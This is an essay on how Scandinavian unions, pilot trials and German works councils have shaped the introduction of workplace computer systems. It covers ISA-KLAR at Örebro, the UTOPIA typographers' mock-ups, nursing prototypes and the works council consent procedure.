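### What the repair workers found

The group began with a report on what worked well and badly in the shop. The members thought the change from piecework to fixed monthly wages was extremely important, both for solidarity and for the quality of the repairs. Their complaints were mostly about planning. Work reached the engines at an uneven rate, and people spent much of their time looking for missing tools and spare parts. The premises were draughty, and some jobs forced workers into positions that damaged their health. The uncertainty about ISA-KLAR made all this worse.

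These findings gave the union an argument about efficiency as well as about skill. ISA-KLAR's instructions would tell a mechanic to fetch tools A and B, but would not ensure that the tools were where the mechanic could find them. The union's representatives therefore demanded in management's project groups that the State Railways sort out the planning, the supply of materials and the organisation of the work before discussing measuring work times by computer.

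It had no effect. Ehn writes that management and its consultants went on developing ISA-KLAR "under the cover of technical discussions", and that the future of planning in the shop was never on the agenda. The union now knew what it wanted and why, but the project groups could decide only questions that management put to them.

The union's investigation group finished its basic study in June 1977, and the local union committee and the researchers spent another year following it up. The group concluded that the State Railways had to stop ISA-KLAR until the two sides reached a co-determination agreement regulating how management designed and used the system. The national union backed this demand at the local union's request, and management then officially accepted the union's position. Ehn does not date the stop, but the order of his account suggests that it happened between June 1977 and May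 1978.

So the union had halted the system without any formal right to refuse it. The Joint Regulation Act, in force from January 1977, still left the final decision to the employer, but management had agreed to delay the system until it and the union reached an agreement.

Management next appointed two planning groups to build and test a planning model, one group for railway truck components and one for work on certain types of engine. Each had two repair workers, a supervisor and a production technician. The union filled the workers' seats with people from its own investigation, and the investigation group supported them. In practice the repair workers did the design work, and a technical specialist who reviewed their proposals made only minor adjustments.

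They proposed that every worker take part in the whole repair, from taking the engine apart through crack testing and welding to final installation. Workers would train for all the jobs and rotate between them, and each team would plan its own work. ISA-KLAR was based on the opposite, Taylorist idea.

The repair workers' claim to have shown that the shop could work well without ISA-KLAR goes a little far. They had little time and produced a design for the work, which a specialist found sound. Ehn gives no figures for repair times or costs under the new arrangement, so it can't be compared with what ISA-KLAR would have achieved. But the union now had its own plan for improving the shop, so it no longer had to defend the shop as it was, with its draughts and missing spanners, against a modern system.

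### The demands of May 1978

In May 1978 the local union set out what it had learned as a list of demands, to serve as a basis for local agreements. Some were about the shop's future. The State Railways should keep repair work in-house, and changes to make the work more efficient should not reduce the need for skilled repairers or bring back time measurement and incentive pay in any form. Seven more demands covered how management should run any future design project:

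1. Management negotiates the directives for a project with the union before the project starts.
2. The union approves the design methods.
3. Investigations cover changes in employment, the work environment, the organisation of work and workers' chances to co-operate, influence decisions and develop in their daily work, as well as technical and economic questions.
4. The union gets the resources it needs to conduct a parallel, independent investigation.
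5. Management counts the cost of those resources as part of the investment.
6. Union representatives and users take part in the design work as a matter of course, and the project plan allows for it.
7. Participants get the training that the union considers necessary.

Almost every item addresses something that had gone wrong since 1974. The union had joined the project after the central administration had set its direction, so it now wanted to negotiate the direction. Its representatives had sat in groups whose method was to break repairs into timed steps, so it asked for the right to approve the method. This would have given the union a veto over how management designed a system. It did not ask for a veto over the finished system, though an employer that needed consent for its methods would struggle to produce a system the union strongly opposed. Ehn presents the list as the basis for negotiation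 and does not record which items the State Railways conceded.

The two demands about resources deal with a problem all these projects had, which was who would pay. An investigation that depends on outside funders is independent only as long as they want it to be. The metalworkers had applied to a research council whose responsible committee sat in an employers' building. DEMOS began with one year's money from a Swedish research foundation, Riksbankens Jubileumsfond, a decision Ehn later considered brave because none of the five researchers yet had a doctorate. The researchers then had to win over a public work environment fund, whose chairman, a former leader of the metalworkers' union, told them how to write the application. When DEMOS's successor UTOPIA applied to a Swedish public fund for occupational safety, the graphic employers' association vetoed the grant.

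Under the Örebro demands, the employer would pay for a second opinion on a computer system, and the union would decide how to use the money. A manager comparing the system with other investments would have to include that cost. Australia later had something similar, when the Public Sector Union and the Australian Taxation Office launched a research centre, URCOT, to help the office's workers influence ten years of new computer systems. Kyng, writing in 1995, does not say who paid for it. He knew of no other current project on the scale of the Scandinavian ones.

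Bjerknes and Bratteteig write that the negotiation model from DEMOS more or less institutionalises the conflict between employers and workers. That is a fair description, and the union would probably have welcomed it. Under the model, management and the union investigate separately, then negotiate over both sets of findings. The alternative at Örebro had been a single investigation with union members present, which appeared to reach agreement because nobody had prepared a basis for disagreeing.

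### What became of ISA-KLAR

Karlsson said at the 2008 seminar that the State Railways eventually shut ISA-KLAR down, but he gave no date. He said the turning point came when the local union's representatives got to work with the employer's central representatives, who began to understand that they could not run a project that way. Karlsson also credits DEMOS with laying the foundation for *Effektivitet genom samverkan* ("Efficiency through co-operation"), a programme that the State Railways and their unions started about ten years later. By 2008 it applied to the whole railway sector.

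For the long-term effects at Örebro, which the DEMOS researchers did not evaluate themselves, Ehn relies on a 1988 report by Brulin from a later project on democracy at work in the State Railways. Brulin attributed what had happened in the shop over the decade to the union's own perspective, its use of the collective agreement on the design and use of computer systems, and a real dialogue with management. He summed up the union's perspective with the title of the DEMOS report from Örebro, "We are opposed to Detailed Control". He also noted that the repair shop had a new managing director, whose idea of an efficient organisation largely overlapped with the union's.

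The union can hardly take all the credit for a policy that the new director would have favoured anyway. But a director who wanted self-planning teams in Örebro around 1980 would have found that the workforce had already designed them.

### Which factor did the work

One workshop is not enough evidence to cleanly separate the effects of the investigation, the national union's backing, the new law and the sympathetic director, but the order of events rules out some explanations.

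The union had held seats in the project groups for two years without influence, so seats were not enough. The investigation changed what the union asked for. In 1976 it complained about timings, which management could have corrected. By 1977 it objected to the principle behind the system and argued from the daily running of the shop that the State Railways should see to other things first. Management could not meet that objection with a technical adjustment.

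At *Svenska Dagbladet*, DEMOS's newspaper site in Stockholm, the union also chose an investigation group to work on the new computer systems. According to Björn Burell, who took part, the employer came to recognise the group's competence, and its members joined the company's own project group. The Örebro representatives had joined the same kind of group with no preparation. Burell called the self-confidence that the unions gained from DEMOS a very big benefit, but he did not describe any change to a particular system at the newspaper. Confidence is hard to measure but probably matters when a worker has to deal with a consultant. An investigation that lets users choose the problem may also lead away from computers altogether. At the department store PUB, the researchers started with the planning system but found that technology was not the staff's main concern. The work turned to how people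 could co-operate better, and they reached the cash register system only later.

Stopping ISA-KLAR took more than knowledge. The union's representatives took a well-founded demand into the project groups and got nowhere. Management gave way when the local union left those groups and asked for a halt, with the national union behind it. The central administration had decided on ISA-KLAR for several workshops at once, so the managers in Örebro may not have had the authority to drop it, whatever they thought of the repair workers' report. A national union could deal with the people who did. Karlsson's memory of central managers changing their minds fits this explanation. Kyng describes the strategy of these early projects as "local action based on central support", and Örebro needed both.

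The law probably helped less than its reputation at the time suggested. The union started its investigation before the Joint Regulation Act took effect, and the Act did not oblige the State Railways to accept a halt. But it did make a co-determination agreement a normal thing to ask for. The public sector signed one in 1978, and a state employer that expected to do so may have seen little point in fighting over a system the agreement would soon cover. Elsewhere the Act's early effects were modest. Lennart Lennerlöf, a Swedish work researcher, followed co-determination from half a year before the Act took effect until a year and a half after, and found that the main change was to move such questions up from the workplace to the company's negotiators. In Örebro the repair workers had already investigated the system by then, so their negotiators could use the findings.

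If the new director arrived after the halt, as Brulin's account of the following decade implies, he cannot have caused it, but his arrival may well explain why nobody revived the system. An employer who still wants the system when a delay ends can have it, so a union that wins a delay has to hope that the managers change their minds or leave.

Karlsson's account is awkward for the DEMOS researchers. They took the conflict perspective, in which explanation does not settle disputes of this kind, but Karlsson, who had been through the dispute, said it ended because managers came to understand. Perhaps both are right. If missing tools and parts were the real cause of delay, ISA-KLAR was a poor investment for the State Railways as well as a threat to the mechanics, and managers had reason to want to know what the union found. A harder test would be a system that saved the employer a lot of money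 by making the work worse. Better information would then give managers no reason to stop, and the union would have to rely more on the law or a strike threat than it did in Örebro.

Much of this account comes from Ehn, one of the researchers, and Karlsson, who was on the union's side. Managers at the State Railways might have told it differently, perhaps giving more weight to cost or to technical problems with the system. But the main events do not depend on interpretation. ISA-KLAR was due to be introduced, the union asked for a halt, management agreed, and the system was dropped.

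### Denmark: teaching others to investigate

The Danish project DUE (democracy, education and computing) addressed the next difficulty, that few local unions would ever have a team of researchers to help them. It started from much the same point as NJMF and DEMOS, but its best-documented result is a course rather than a change to any one company's system. Kyng, who worked on DUE, reports that over 13 years, 300 to 500 people a year took a one-week course on how a local union can deal with computers. That is 3,900 to 6,500 shop stewards and other workers in a country of about five million. In Sweden, the textbook that Ehn and Åke Sandberg wrote from DEMOS sold more than 7,000 copies in a couple of years.

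The project also produced two simple techniques for people who would never read a system description. One was the "true story", which told workers about a computer system's faults through the experience of someone who had used it. The other was a visit to a workplace that already had such a system, where they could question people in the same trade. A typist learns more about how a new terminal will affect her day from another typist than from a flow chart, and a union branch can arrange the visit without a researcher or a grant.

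Kyng believes the courses were crucial in helping many Danish unions start their own investigations. Attendance figures don't show how many unions did so, or how many of those changed anything. In the Danish case studies that Kraft and Bansler collected, local unions were short of both knowledge and time. A week's course can add some knowledge but does little about the shortage of time. The Örebro group had 14 members and met for more than a year, and the union could call in researchers. Most people who took the Danish course were the only ones at their workplace who had taken it.

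More study could not make up for the lack of good systems on the market, which Kyng writes was a more serious limit than the researchers had imagined. The Örebro repair workers could answer ISA-KLAR with a plan that did not use a computer, because their trade did not need one. Newspaper workers facing the end of paste-up could not do the same, because their employers were going to buy some system for making up pages, and the available ones had not been designed with the workers in mind.

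## Trials before adoption: mock-ups, prototypes and pilot sites

At a newspaper in the 1970s, an assistant editor sketched each page, and a graphic worker then worked out the exact layout and pasted in the text and pictures. Andersen's *UTOPIA and the Metainterface* describes how computers threatened the graphic worker's job, because an editor with the right equipment could put text and pictures on the page directly. According to Göransdotter (2024), the graphic unions feared that employers wanted tools almost anyone could use, which would devalue the trade and lower its wages.

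In the UTOPIA project, the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union tried to design its own system and test it before any newspaper had to choose one. About fifteen people took part, five of them graphic workers. Two Swedish public bodies paid for most of it, according to Lundin's *Designing Democracy* (2011).

### Why the written descriptions failed

The researchers began as system developers usually did. They interviewed the typographers, drew diagrams of how information moved from one step to the next, and tried to turn these into a list of requirements. Ehn reports that they ran into severe difficulties, and Bjerknes and Bratteteig explain that the diagrams were too abstract for the researchers and typographers to discuss.

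The typographers could name their tools and materials, such as the knife, the galley and the page ground, and describe the order of the work. They picked up the body text with the knife, placed it at the bottom of its area, adjusted it to the line, and fetched the headline once the text fit. A programmer could use that account to build a system with separate commands to select, move and align a block of text.

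But the account leaves out how a typographer handles the knife and how he can tell that a page is well balanced. Ehn explains the gap with a comparison from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein between knowing the height of Mont Blanc, which a person can state, and knowing how a clarinet sounds, which is just as real but cannot be stated in the same way. Knowing a good page is more like knowing the sound of a clarinet. Typographers learn to recognise one from examples, and they can show a colleague a good page and a bad one more easily than they can write down the rule that separates them.

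A second problem was that the typographers had no experience of the equipment they were supposed to specify. In 1982 only advanced research laboratories had desktop laser printers. Ehn recalls that typographers had never heard of them and found the idea of a cheap one "unreal". Even careful interviews would not have led them to ask for one.

Written requirements also hide misunderstandings. A typographer and a programmer can both agree to "the user can crop a picture" while imagining different things, and discover this only when the program exists and is expensive to change.

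### Making up pages on cardboard

Before it built anything, the group visited trade fairs, vendors, research laboratories and newspapers with different generations of equipment. It set aside much more time for the typographers and researchers to teach each other their trades. Then, from 1982, it furnished a "technology laboratory" at the Swedish Center for Working Life in Stockholm, where typographers could work as though the new equipment already existed.

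Most of the equipment described in *Co-operative Design*, by Bødker, Ehn and colleagues, was mocked up, including wooden mice, a cardboard laser printer and paper menus. Colour slides showed what the screen would display at each step of a job, and the group also pasted the pictures on the walls in sequence. The group had one real graphic workstation for prototypes, which were simple working versions of the programs. They used a box of waxed cards to try out different ways of dividing the work among people.

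When a typographer used the mock-up to lay out a page, the trial revealed several kinds of knowledge that the interviews had missed.

- *Faults that appear only during the work.* One typographer found that the screen should be bigger, because in page make-up he needed to see a full spread, that is, two facing pages at once. He could easily have said this in an interview, but it came up when he tried to do the job.
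- *Actions that are hard to describe.* When the typographer explained what he meant by cropping a picture, he cropped one. The designers saw the movement and the judgement together, and had no need to guess what the word covered.
- *Comparisons.* A typographer could show that he got a well-balanced page when the system worked one way and a poor one when it worked another way, without having to define balance.
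- *Technical limits.* The designers answered the demand for a bigger screen with a price. Displays larger than 22 inches with more than 2,000 by 2,000 pixels were very expensive at the time. The group could then discuss how much the full spread was worth.

With the cardboard printer, knowledge passed the other way, from the designers to the typographers. It was an empty box with "desktop laser printer" written on top. It reminded the typographers of the proof machine they had used in the days of lead type to check pages on paper, and suggested that they could have something like it again. They learned more from the box than they would have from an expert announcing that laser printers were coming, because they could use it to work out when in the job they would want a proof.

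The trials changed what the group was designing. *A Tool Perspective on Design of Interactive Computer Support for Skilled Workers* (Ehn and Kyng, 1984) sets out the resulting approach, which starts from the labour process rather than the flow of data. In practice this meant a set of tools that a trained typographer controls, including a screen suited to whole pages. The group wrote its requirements accordingly and published them in 1983. Lundin reports that unions then used them in collective bargaining and local negotiations, as guidelines on what to demand from any new system. Typographers at newspapers outside the UTOPIA project could therefore use the results of its trials in their own negotiations.

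It is harder to establish how many of the individual demands ended up in a finished product. Bjerknes and Bratteteig write that the vendor based its pilot system mainly on the specification, so the system may have departed from it in places.

Ehn acknowledges some of the method's weaknesses. He reports that most users in the Scandinavian projects found design work boring, sometimes to the point of dropping out. He also accepts that starting from an existing skill may hinder a really new design, which might need other skills and other users. This mattered for typographers in the early 1980s, because within a few years desktop publishing would let office workers lay out their own documents, and skilled typographers in a trial were unlikely to recommend that.

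The group had also chosen who tested the mock-up. Göransdotter describes the union's strategy as, in effect, keeping unskilled workers out of the trade by designing tools for experts. A typist or a journalist testing the same cardboard workstation might have asked for something else. Bjerknes and Bratteteig add that the laboratory, which had no deadlines and no managers with a budget to protect, may have weakened the project's influence on real workplaces. They quote Kaj Grønbæk, a Danish researcher who worked with similar methods and concluded that conflicts "cannot be dealt with or resolved by experimental design". People still have to negotiate any conflicts that prototypes expose.

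### What happened at Aftonbladet

Liber, a state-owned Swedish publishing company, was the main contractor for TIPS, a $10 million project to build a combined text and image system for newspapers. In 1982 Liber offered to test many of UTOPIA's ideas in the system. The first installation was at *Aftonbladet*, a Social Democratic newspaper in Stockholm that was especially friendly to unions.

The UTOPIA group wanted to try out a new way of organising work at the pilot site, as well as the machines. Under its agreement with Liber, its members would take part in the installation, help define the work organisation and recommend training. But the promise came from Liber, the vendor, which did not employ the people whose jobs would change.

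*Aftonbladet* bought the technology, but the group had to abandon its ideas about the work. Two accounts differ on what was to blame. Kraft and Bansler write that the newspaper's management refused to co-operate or to adopt the new work organisation, and that the journalists' union also opposed the experiment.

Ehn attributes UTOPIA's failures to the limited resources of small Scandinavian countries, not to its model of development. In his account, several newspapers tested TIPS, but Liber ran short of capital before it could finish the system as a commercial product and had to sell the rights to a company interested mainly in image processing. He expected the clash between graphic workers and journalists to matter more than the newspaper owners or the vendors, and wrote that the lack of co-operation between unions "may become the decisive factor".

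These accounts mostly explain different failures. The shortage of capital is a good explanation of why other newspapers could not buy a finished TIPS. It cannot explain what happened at *Aftonbladet*, which had bought the technology and could have organised the work around it as the group proposed. Bødker and colleagues write that the project studied a pilot of the image system in real production there. (Bjerknes and Bratteteig state that nobody ever took TIPS into use, but they probably mean the complete system.)

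The evidence on the work organisation favours Kraft and Bansler, but it is somewhat thin. They relied partly on Ehn's 1988 book and were building a case against the union strategy. However, Bødker and colleagues (all UTOPIA veterans, including Ehn) recalled in 2000 that management in the early 1980s opposed the changes in work that the unions suggested. They were describing the period in general, but they had little reason to exaggerate the obstacles at a newspaper that had hosted their pilot.

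The quarrel between the unions was also real. The project's magazine printed a drawing, reproduced by Andersen, of graphic workers, journalists and researchers in a "battle over the midfield". Journalists stood to gain the layout work that the graphic workers were trying to keep, so they had reason to object. Lundin reports as fact that the lack of union co-operation ended the researchers' hopes, but Ehn had written only that it might. Swedish employers had the final say after negotiating, so a management that wanted the new organisation could probably have introduced it over the journalists' objections, but their opposition made it easier for *Aftonbladet* to refuse.

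The graphic workers had much less influence at the newspaper than in the laboratory. When a typographer in the laboratory rejected a small screen, the designers had to deal with the objection because the project belonged partly to the union. At *Aftonbladet* the workers could recommend a way of organising work but could not make the purchase of the machines depend on it, so management could accept the machines and reject the recommendation. A union with a veto over the machines could have insisted on both.

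Kyng writes that neither the unions nor the researchers went on designing systems in this way after UTOPIA, because the conditions such projects needed "did not come into being". According to Kyng, the Nordic employers' association thought the project such a success for the unions that it decided to copy UTOPIA, so that newspapers would depend less on vendors.

### Nurses testing their own system

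The Florence project, which began in 1984, moved the trial out of the laboratory. Its Norwegian researchers worried that large computer manufacturers would have too much influence over workplaces, and thought systems built on a profession's knowledge would be a good response. They chose nursing partly because most nurses were women, unlike the workers in the earlier union projects, and partly because nurses work closely with other professions.

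Together with the nurses, they built two prototypes and then a pilot system, and tested them in actual hospital work. They used at least two wards so that the design would not depend on the habits of a single workplace. The trials showed that designers could build a system for nurses as a profession, but had to tailor each application to a particular ward before it became useful, because it depended so heavily on how that ward organised its work and even on how its rooms were arranged. A laboratory test could hardly have shown this. Doctors and nursing assistants also joined the project group, since they worked on the wards too.

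The researchers had decided in advance to judge a system by its benefit to the people using it, not to the organisation as a whole. One ward kept using the pilot system after the project ended. This is better evidence of that benefit than praise in an interview, because no researchers were there to encourage its use.

But the system had no connection to the hospital's other computer systems, and Bjerknes and Bratteteig think it would have been more useful with one. This is a common weakness of small trials. A ward can run a small program by itself, but eventually the hospital buys a system that covers every ward, and the local program must then be connected to it or dropped. The nurses' favourable verdict gave them no say in that purchase. Bjerknes and Bratteteig concluded that Florence had not done much for democracy in the hospital as a whole, because it served one profession and looked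 at particular work situations.

### A trial that management ended

An employer can also stop a trial that the workers want to continue. The historian David Noble describes such a case at General Electric's aircraft engine plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, in *Forces of Production* (1984). In the 1960s the plant was using numerically controlled lathes, which cut metal by following instructions on punched tape. Managers had expected the tape to replace much of the machinist's skill. The machines produced less than they had hoped, and the company and the union disagreed over how much to pay the operators.

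Towards the end of the decade the company started its Pilot Program. A group of machinists ran their part of the shop without a foreman, divided the work among themselves and received extra pay. Management closed the programme in the 1970s. According to Noble, it did so mainly to keep control of the shop floor. The union wanted to extend the arrangement, but managers did not want machinists making decisions that had belonged to supervisors.

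Noble was a severe critic of American management, and the case supports his general argument that managers chose machines partly to control workers. A manager at Lynn might have put more weight on the cost of the extra pay. Either way, the machinists had no right to have the experiment continue if it went well. General Electric, as the employer, had started it and could end it, and no agreed measure of success prevented the company from doing so.

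*Aftonbladet*'s management refused to begin a trial of a new work organisation, while General Electric allowed one at Lynn and later withdrew it. Workers in both places could use the new machines, and the dispute was over who would decide how they were used.

### What pilots in hospitals and offices change

Most trials today are run without a union's backing. A hospital or public office that plans to introduce a system first runs it in one department. Jørgen Bansler, who in 1992 had judged the union strategy a failure, later studied such pilots with Morten Hertzum, Jesper Simonsen and Erling Havn. Their *Pilot Implementation* (2012) defines a pilot as a field test of a properly engineered but unfinished system, in its intended setting and with real data. The purpose is to learn about the system's value, its design or the risks of introducing it.

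The word "unfinished" is important in that definition, because a department that tests a finished product can learn to live with it but has little chance of changing it. Real data matter too, because a nurse who enters invented patients on a quiet afternoon will not find out what happens when four real patients arrive together.

In 2005, Hertzum and Simonsen took part in a trial of this kind at the stroke unit of Roskilde Hospital in Denmark. For five days the staff used an electronic patient record instead of paper. The record was not yet connected to the hospital's other systems, so people in a back room transferred information by hand around the clock, and the clinicians could work as if it were connected. Like the cardboard printer, the trial simulated missing technology, but on a much larger scale and with real patients.

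The researchers measured improvements in team conferences, ward rounds and nursing handovers. At handovers, one nurse had traditionally read the notes aloud to the next shift, but with the record projected on a wall, the nurses started to read it together. Nobody had asked for this change, and no requirement written beforehand could have included it, because the nurses themselves did not know they would do it.

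Studies like these cannot show how often a pilot changes a system and how often it merely prepares staff for its arrival. Each follows one or a few pilots, usually in places that welcomed researchers and were probably more willing than most to make changes. The studies do show that a pilot can reveal new uses and faults within days. Whether anybody acts on these findings depends on which decisions the organisation has left open.

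Kyng wrote in 1995 that users traditionally joined a development project only at the end, either for training on the finished system or for final tests of the interface, when the system's functions could no longer change. Until then, managers had spoken for them. A pilot at that stage can improve the wording of a menu and the training course, but it will rarely change the division of work between nurses and doctors, because the designers settled that much earlier.

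Bødker and colleagues met the same problem in three Danish companies, Bang & Olufsen, Danfoss and Kommunedata. In the early 1990s the companies had set up usability laboratories, where specialists watch people try a product and note where they go wrong. The researchers found that such laboratories had a weak influence on design, because their staff analysed and evaluated what others had already made, with little co-operation between designers, testers and users. All three companies wanted to get out of the laboratory and involve users more.

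Standard software narrows the choice further. In a project with the Aarhus branch of the Danish National Labour Inspection Service, some of the UTOPIA researchers worked with programs that the office could adapt but not redesign. Managers and ordinary staff both took part, and the researchers later found that the office was still using much of what it had learned. But local adjustment could not solve every problem, because some decisions about consistency and technical complexity had to be made above the branch. Staff also had trouble getting time away from their normal duties to take part. The researchers later admitted that a friendly atmosphere could easily mislead them "until the real power issues show up".

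### Trials that can end in refusal

Many organisations use the word "pilot" for the first stage of a rollout they have already decided on. Suppose a hospital has signed a contract for a new medication system and told its wards that one will start in March and the others in May. The March ward will find errors, and the supplier will probably correct some of them. But nothing the staff find can keep the system out of the other wards, so they have no trial right.

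A few practical facts usually show which kind of pilot it is. The most important is whether the buyer can still afford to withdraw, which is much easier with a contract for one department and an option on the rest than with a contract for everything. The old way of working must also remain available. If the hospital has already dismissed the people who kept the paper records, the ward cannot go back to paper however badly the trial goes.

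It also helps if the parties agree beforehand on what would count as failure. A pilot produces both complaints and praise, and without an agreed standard the project's sponsors can dismiss the complaints as teething troubles. Many of them are, because people work more slowly with almost any new system in its first weeks. A standard such as "no more medication errors than before by the third month" allows for this early period but can still show that the system has failed.

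Finally, someone must have the power to declare a trial a failure. The Schindler mechanics could judge their one-year trial a failure, but their judgment only obliged both sides to work on changes. At Lynn the employer could end the trial, and the machinists could not prolong it. In the UTOPIA laboratory the typographers could reject a design outright, but no newspaper had promised to follow their advice. A trial would have much of the force of a veto if a works agreement gave employee representatives the right, subject to arbitration, to stop a system's general introduction after a failed pilot.

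Such a right would still do little about harms that appear only after the pilot ends. Five days in a stroke unit can show whether nurses find the information they need, but not whether a nurse or a mechanic will lose a skill over five years of following a program's suggestions. Enthusiasts also often run the pilots, and they may get extra support that later departments will not. A fair trial therefore needs to take place in an ordinary department, and users need a right to reopen the question once the system is in general use.

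Swedish white-collar unions were able to have equipment tested before purchase without running a trial in each workplace. Their confederation, TCO, certified computer equipment against its own requirements and let approved products carry its label. By 2000, according to Bødker and colleagues, more than 100 million people worldwide had a computer or at least a screen with the label, most of them unaware that a Swedish union organisation ran it. Support from user organisations had made the certificate a market advantage, so manufacturers had a reason to meet the requirements even for customers the unions would never represent. Certification suits properties that a laboratory can measure once for everybody, such as those of a display screen, but it could not have settled who should make up the pages at *Aftonbladet*.

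## Where the employer needs consent: German works councils and union contracts

A Nordic employer can usually buy the computer system it wants once it has consulted or negotiated, but a German employer often needs the consent of its works council. Employees elect the council to represent everyone at a workplace, whether or not they belong to a union. Since the 1970s, the council has had a right of consent over technical devices that monitor staff, which in practice include most workplace software.

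The council's veto is not absolute, because an outside ruling can replace its consent. The veto also exists only where employees have elected a council, and well under half of Germany's private-sector employees work in workplaces with one.

### Which systems need consent

Section 87(1) of the Works Constitution Act lists the matters that an employer cannot settle alone. Number 6 covers introducing and using technical devices "designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees", in the Federal Ministry of Justice's English translation. The obvious example in the 1970s was a camera over an assembly line.

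The Federal Labour Court, Germany's highest court for employment disputes, reads the clause much more widely. The clause covers any device suitable for monitoring, whatever the employer intends, as the law firm Noerr explains in *Can the works council act as an employer?* Almost any program that people log in to is suitable, because it records who did what and when. In 2016 the court applied the rule to a blood donation service's Facebook page, where visitors could post comments about individual employees.

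A good argument for this reading is that employees cannot see what their employer intends, and intentions can change once the records exist. A manager who would never have bought a system to time staff may still look at the timings when deciding whom to dismiss. But the reading also turned a rule about surveillance into a rule about software in general, and employers' lawyers have objected to it ever since.

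The council has much less power over what a system does to people's work. Under section 90 the employer must inform it in good time about planned working procedures, including the use of AI, and consult it about the effects on employees' jobs, but then the employer decides. The council can demand remedies under section 91 only if a change obviously contradicts established findings of ergonomics and places a special burden on employees. If a change leaves employees without the skills they need, section 97 gives the council a say in their retraining. If people lose their jobs because of a system, the council can usually force the employer to agree to compensation, but not to keep the old way of working.

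If the locomotive repair shop in Örebro had been in Germany, its works council could have withheld consent to ISA-KLAR because the system rested on measured work times. The mechanics' main objection was that they would no longer plan their own work, and on that the council would only have had a right to be consulted. A sensible council would have used its right to withhold consent to get serious talks about planning. Councils therefore have a reason to look for monitoring in every system, and employers have a reason to suspect that the council's real objection is something else. Luther, a law firm that advises employers, complains that some councils obstruct software and exercise co-determination for its own sake.

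The right is also purely defensive. Noerr explains that if the employer decides to record working time electronically, the council has a say in how. It cannot use number 6 to get a system the employer does not want.

### From proposal to binding ruling

Suppose the warehouse company with the paper picking lists is in Germany, and its new system will also record how long each worker's trips to the shelves take.

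1. *Information.* The company must tell the works council about the system while it is still a plan and hand over the documents the council needs. The council may call in outside experts, normally only if it can show that it needs them. If it has to assess AI, the Act takes the need for an expert as given, although the two sides still have to agree the details. The employer pays, much as the Örebro repair workers had demanded in 1978.
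2. *Talks.* The two sides try to write a works agreement, which binds the employer and protects every employee at the workplace. For the picking system it might specify who can see the times, when the company must delete them, and whether a supervisor can use them in a disciplinary case. The Act forbids industrial action between the employer and the council, so the council cannot call a strike over the system.
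3. *Conciliation committee.* If the talks fail, either side can take the dispute to a conciliation committee (*Einigungsstelle*). Each side appoints the same number of members, and they agree on an independent chair. If they cannot agree, the labour court appoints one. The employer pays for the committee too.
4. *Ruling.* The members first vote without the chair. If they are tied, they discuss the matter again and the chair joins the next vote. The two sides have equal numbers, so the chair often decides. Neither side can block a ruling by staying away, because the others may then decide without it. The committee must take fair account of the interests of both the business and the employees, and its ruling replaces the missing agreement.
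5. *Appeal.* Either side has two weeks to complain to the labour court that the committee exceeded its powers.

The committee can allow a system with conditions. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a law firm's overview for employers, describes the committee's task as deciding whether and under what conditions the company may use a tool. For example, the committee could let the warehouse company use the picking system but stop it from storing the times under workers' names.

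Either side can usually end a works agreement with three months' notice. On matters where the committee can rule, though, the terms still apply until the two sides replace them. So a company that agrees to delete the workers' times cannot cancel that promise once it depends on the system.

### Going ahead without consent

According to Covington, if an employer skips these steps, the council can ask a labour court for an injunction that blocks a new system, or suspends one already in use, until the two sides have completed the procedure. A court may also treat measures taken without consent as ineffective, in which case employees did not have to follow instructions based on the system. A newly elected council can claim the right of consent over a system that the employer installed before the council existed.

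The Schindler mechanics in Norway also had a consent clause, but they had to use the disputed update while the dispute was pending. In Germany the delay falls more on the employer, so a ruling in the council's favour is less likely to come after staff have got used to the system.

Austrian law goes further on monitoring that affects human dignity. Eurofound's *Austria* (2023) explains that an employer needs a works agreement before introducing such monitoring, and that using it without one is unlawful. No arbitration body can impose an agreement, so the works council has an absolute veto, although the two sides can still dispute whether a given system affects human dignity.

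### What delay, arbitration and veto are worth

An invented example shows how these rights change an employer's choices. Suppose the picking system is worth 100 to the company as designed, and 80 if the supplier redesigns it to stop timing individual workers. Each month of delay costs the company 5, and for simplicity the company cares about nothing else.

If the company only has to consult the council, it listens politely and installs the original, because 100 is more than 80.

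If the council has a right to delay, the result depends on how long the delay can last. A company that insists on the original design and waits *D* months ends up with 100 − 5*D*, while one that agrees to the redesign at once gets 80. The two are equal at four months, so the company does better by redesigning only if the delay would be longer than that.

Now suppose a committee decides after three months, and let *p* be the probability that it orders the redesign. The wait costs the company 15 either way. The company gets 85 if it wins and 65 if it loses, an average of 85 − 20*p*. When *p* is above one quarter, this is less than the 80 it would get by redesigning the system without going to the committee. The company therefore does better to agree to the redesign whenever the council has more than a one-in-four chance, even if the council would probably lose.

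If the council has an absolute veto, a company that rejects its terms gets no system, which is worth 0. The company would therefore accept even a redesign worth 10.

| Employees' right | What the company gets by holding out | When it accepts the redesign worth 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | 100 | Never |
| Delay of *D* months | 100 − 5*D* | If the delay is over 4 months |
| Ruling after 3 months | 85 − 20*p* on average | If *p* is above one quarter |
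| Absolute veto | 0 | Always |

Employers object to a veto because a works council can use it to win a large concession even when its objection is weak. Arbitration limits how much the council can get. If the arbitration committee is equally likely to side with the council or the company, the company will refuse any demand that would leave it worse off than the average of the two possible rulings.

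Delay still gives the council some bargaining power even when its case is weak. If it is certain to lose, it can still cost the company 15 by insisting on a ruling. A council with no real complaint about the picking system could ask for a better canteen, and the company would pay up to 15 to end the dispute. The company's best defence is to open talks early. If it does so three months before the system is ready, the wait costs nothing and the council has to rely on the merits of its case.

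The example leaves out how much the redesign is worth to the pickers. If it is worth 30 to them, the redesign is the better choice overall, since the company loses only 20. If it is worth 5, the company should get its original system. Neither a delay nor a veto distinguishes between these cases, but a committee that has to consider both sides' interests at least has a reason to ask how much the pickers would gain.

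### Whether consent blocks technology

CMS's *Labour and employment law 2026* (2026), also by a law firm that advises companies, reports that the right regularly causes significant delays to software updates, new IT systems and AI applications, even those whose main purpose is not monitoring, and that some companies give up on digital projects as a result. International groups notice the delays most, because they can introduce the same system in other countries without a comparable wait. Lawyers are more likely to see disputes than quick agreements, however, so the report may overstate how common these problems are.

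Survey evidence is more mixed. In *Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?*, Genz, Bellmann and Matthes (2019) linked the 2016 round of a large annual survey of German workplaces to employment records. Workplaces with a works council had less digital technology than otherwise similar workplaces without one, a statistically significant difference. But where many employees did physically demanding work, councils were associated with more digital technology.

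This is roughly what we would expect if councils welcomed machines that reduce physical strain and were slower to accept those that mainly replace or measure workers. But the survey recorded how much technology a workplace had, not what the employer could do with the data, which is what an agreement under number 6 mostly affects. Two workplaces could have the same picking system and very different rules about who sees workers' picking times.

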